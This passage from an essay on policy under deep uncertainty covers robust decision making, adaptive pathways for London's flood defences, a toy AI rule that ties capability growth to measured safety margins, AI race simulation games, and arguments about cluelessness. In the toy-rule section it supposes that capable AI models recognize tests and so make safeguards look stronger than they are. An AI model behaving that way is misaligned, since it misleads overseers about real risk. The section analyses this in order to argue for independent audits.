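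Suppose a city's water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The search finds 150 futures in which rainfall drops by more than a tenth and demand grows by more than 1% a year. The plan fails in 120 of them, which is 80% of those futures and 60% of all the failures. The city can then look for a remedy for those conditions. A pipeline that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 50 under those conditions is worth building if they are more than 20% likely. People who disagree about the climate only have to say whether they think the chance is above or below 20%.

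The tuna scientists had to agree on which models to include and how to weight them. In robust decision making, people postpone that argument until they can see which disagreements affect the choice. The method helps them understand a plan better but doesn't bind them to it.

### Signposts on the Thames

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues plan a sequence of measures instead of a single one. For each measure, they work out under what conditions it would stop being good enough and which measures could follow it. Planners then choose signposts to monitor and a trigger value at which to start preparing the next step.

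London's flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works similarly. It tracks ten indicators, such as sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. If the sea rises faster than expected, the same steps come sooner. In 2023 the Environment Agency moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to decide by 2040 how to protect London later in the century, and to have the chosen solution working by 2070.

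A trigger has to allow for the time the next step takes. Suppose London's existing defences can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise and a new barrier takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, work must start when it has risen 40 cm. If it rises 16 mm a year, starting at 40 cm would leave London without adequate protection for more than 12 years. The right trigger therefore depends on the rate of change as well as the level. Signposts can also give false alarms. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, not because the sea had risen.

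### An AI rule worked by hand

An AI version of the tuna rule would let capabilities grow only as fast as measured safeguards allow. The following illustration uses made-up numbers.

Let $C$ be the capability of the best AI models, where one point is one doubling, and let $S$ be the highest capability that existing safeguards can handle. The safety margin is $S - C$, and the danger begins when it drops below zero. Every six months an authority measures the margin, $\hat m$, and permits growth over the next six months of

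$$g = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat m}{2}\right)$$

or none at all if $\hat m$ is negative. Without the rule, capability would grow by about 1.7 points in six months at METR's November pace. At the start $C$ is 0 and $S$ is 2.

In the first model, safeguards improve by 1 point per period and the measurement is accurate. In the second, they improve by only 0.25 points. The third is like the second, except that more capable AI models are better at recognizing tests, so each point of capability makes the safeguards look half a point better than they are.

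| Period | Fast safeguards: margin | Slow safeguards: margin | Biased measure: measured margin | Biased measure: true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 1.32 | −0.37 |

The rule handles the first two models well, although it contains no forecast of how fast safeguards will improve. When safeguards improve quickly, AI advances by a full point per period. When they improve slowly, AI's growth slows to the same rate, and the margin settles at 0.5.

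With the biased measure, the rule fails in the fourth period, while the authority still measures a comfortable margin of 1.32. An escape clause like the tuna commission's wouldn't help, because the measured margins lie between those of the first two models. These measured margins stay within about 0.1 points of what an accurate measure would show if safeguards improved by 0.7 per period.

Subtracting a fixed safety buffer of 1 point from every measurement would only postpone the failure to the ninth period, because the bias keeps growing. An independent measure would help more. If auditors studied records of real work and found the true margin in period 4, the authority would stop further growth. The safeguards would then catch up two periods later, provided nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime.

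The illustration also assumes that the authority can enforce the limit. Secret training runs could undermine an AI rule just as unreported catches undermined the first tuna rule. And nobody has a scale for comparing safeguards with capabilities.

### Simulating AI policy

The studies of waiting periods come closest to such a test. But Gould and Bostock, and later Lifland, all used the AI Futures Project's model, so if its structure is wrong, their estimates could be wrong in the same way. The tuna scientists would have repeated the test on models built by people who disagree with the AI Futures Project, including some in which bottlenecks stop the acceleration. They would also have tested rules that respond to measurements, because a fixed 60-day wait doesn't adjust to how well safety research is going.

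In other exercises, human players act out the scenarios instead of a mathematical model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players lead governments and AI companies. Races between the players were destabilizing, and cybersecurity was crucial. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), people playing senior American officials faced a cyberattack of unknown origin, and their response depended heavily on who or what they thought was behind it.

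These findings are the organizers' impressions, and a game's designers decide in advance what is possible in it, so the games can't show how often a policy would succeed. They are better at revealing moves that a modeller would have left out, and those moves could then be added to the simulated futures.

### Futures nobody thought of

Scientists can test a rule only on futures that someone has thought of. The tuna rule of 2005 had passed its tests, but the scientists hadn't allowed for such large unreported catches. They designed the current rule to tolerate some unreported catches. After a failure, people can improve their models in this way only if they have survived it.

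Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two ways of being ignorant about the distant effects of an action. In the first, we have no more reason to expect good effects from acting than from not acting. Helping someone across the road, for example, slightly delays the traffic, which might change who meets whom and eventually who is born. The consequences could be enormous, but Greaves argues that we can let such possibilities cancel out and decide on the effects we can foresee.

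Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing AI in one country gives safety researchers there more time, but may let a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose a slowdown is worth 10 if the first effect dominates and −10 if the second does, and the evidence only narrows the chance of the first to between 40% and 70%. The expected value is then between −2 and 4. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 shifts the range to between −1 and 5, which still doesn't settle whether to slow down, whereas any small benefit would have decided between two exactly equal options.

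Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that our position is worse than this, because many possible consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us in any detail. We can't calculate an expected value over outcomes we can't list. We also can't rely on an intuition that a strategy is good overall, since we have little evidence about what matters most in the long run and people keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. An honest estimate would be too vague to rank any strategy above another. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who gives equal weight to all consequences, however distant, has no reason on those grounds to prefer one strategy to another.

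DiGiovanni's later summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject. One premise is that to prefer an action, we must expect, in some sense, that a fully informed version of ourselves would judge it better. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that we might reach that verdict indirectly, without surveying the consequences ourselves. *My soft critique of the unawareness argument, in a nutshell* objects that nobody has shown how well we must understand a decision to trust a best guess rather than suspend judgement. That objection seems fair, but it doesn't show that we understand decisions about the far future well enough to trust our best guesses.

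The argument matters most to people who want to steer the AI transition for the sake of everyone who might ever live. It is not a problem for the tuna commission, which wants a certain amount of fish by a certain date and can check whether it is succeeding. An AI regulator that only wants to keep safeguards ahead of capabilities for the next few years is in a similar position to the commission.

Such people often reply that keeping options open is a robust aim, because later generations will be better able to act on whatever they discover if they are alive and still in control. Arrow and Fisher's option value seems to support this, because in their example being able to decide later never makes a decision-maker worse off.

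But that result assumes that whoever decides later will have the same aims and use the option well. If the next government in their example would build the dam however valuable the valley turned out to be, waiting would give 6 + 7 = 13, which is less than the 14 from building at once. Preserving an option also has side effects, since a slowdown that keeps choices open for one country may change who makes them elsewhere. DiGiovanni's argument implies that we are as unaware of the distant consequences of keeping options open as we are of any other strategy's. The case for keeping options open is more convincing over a few decades, because we have some idea who will be choosing then and what they will want.
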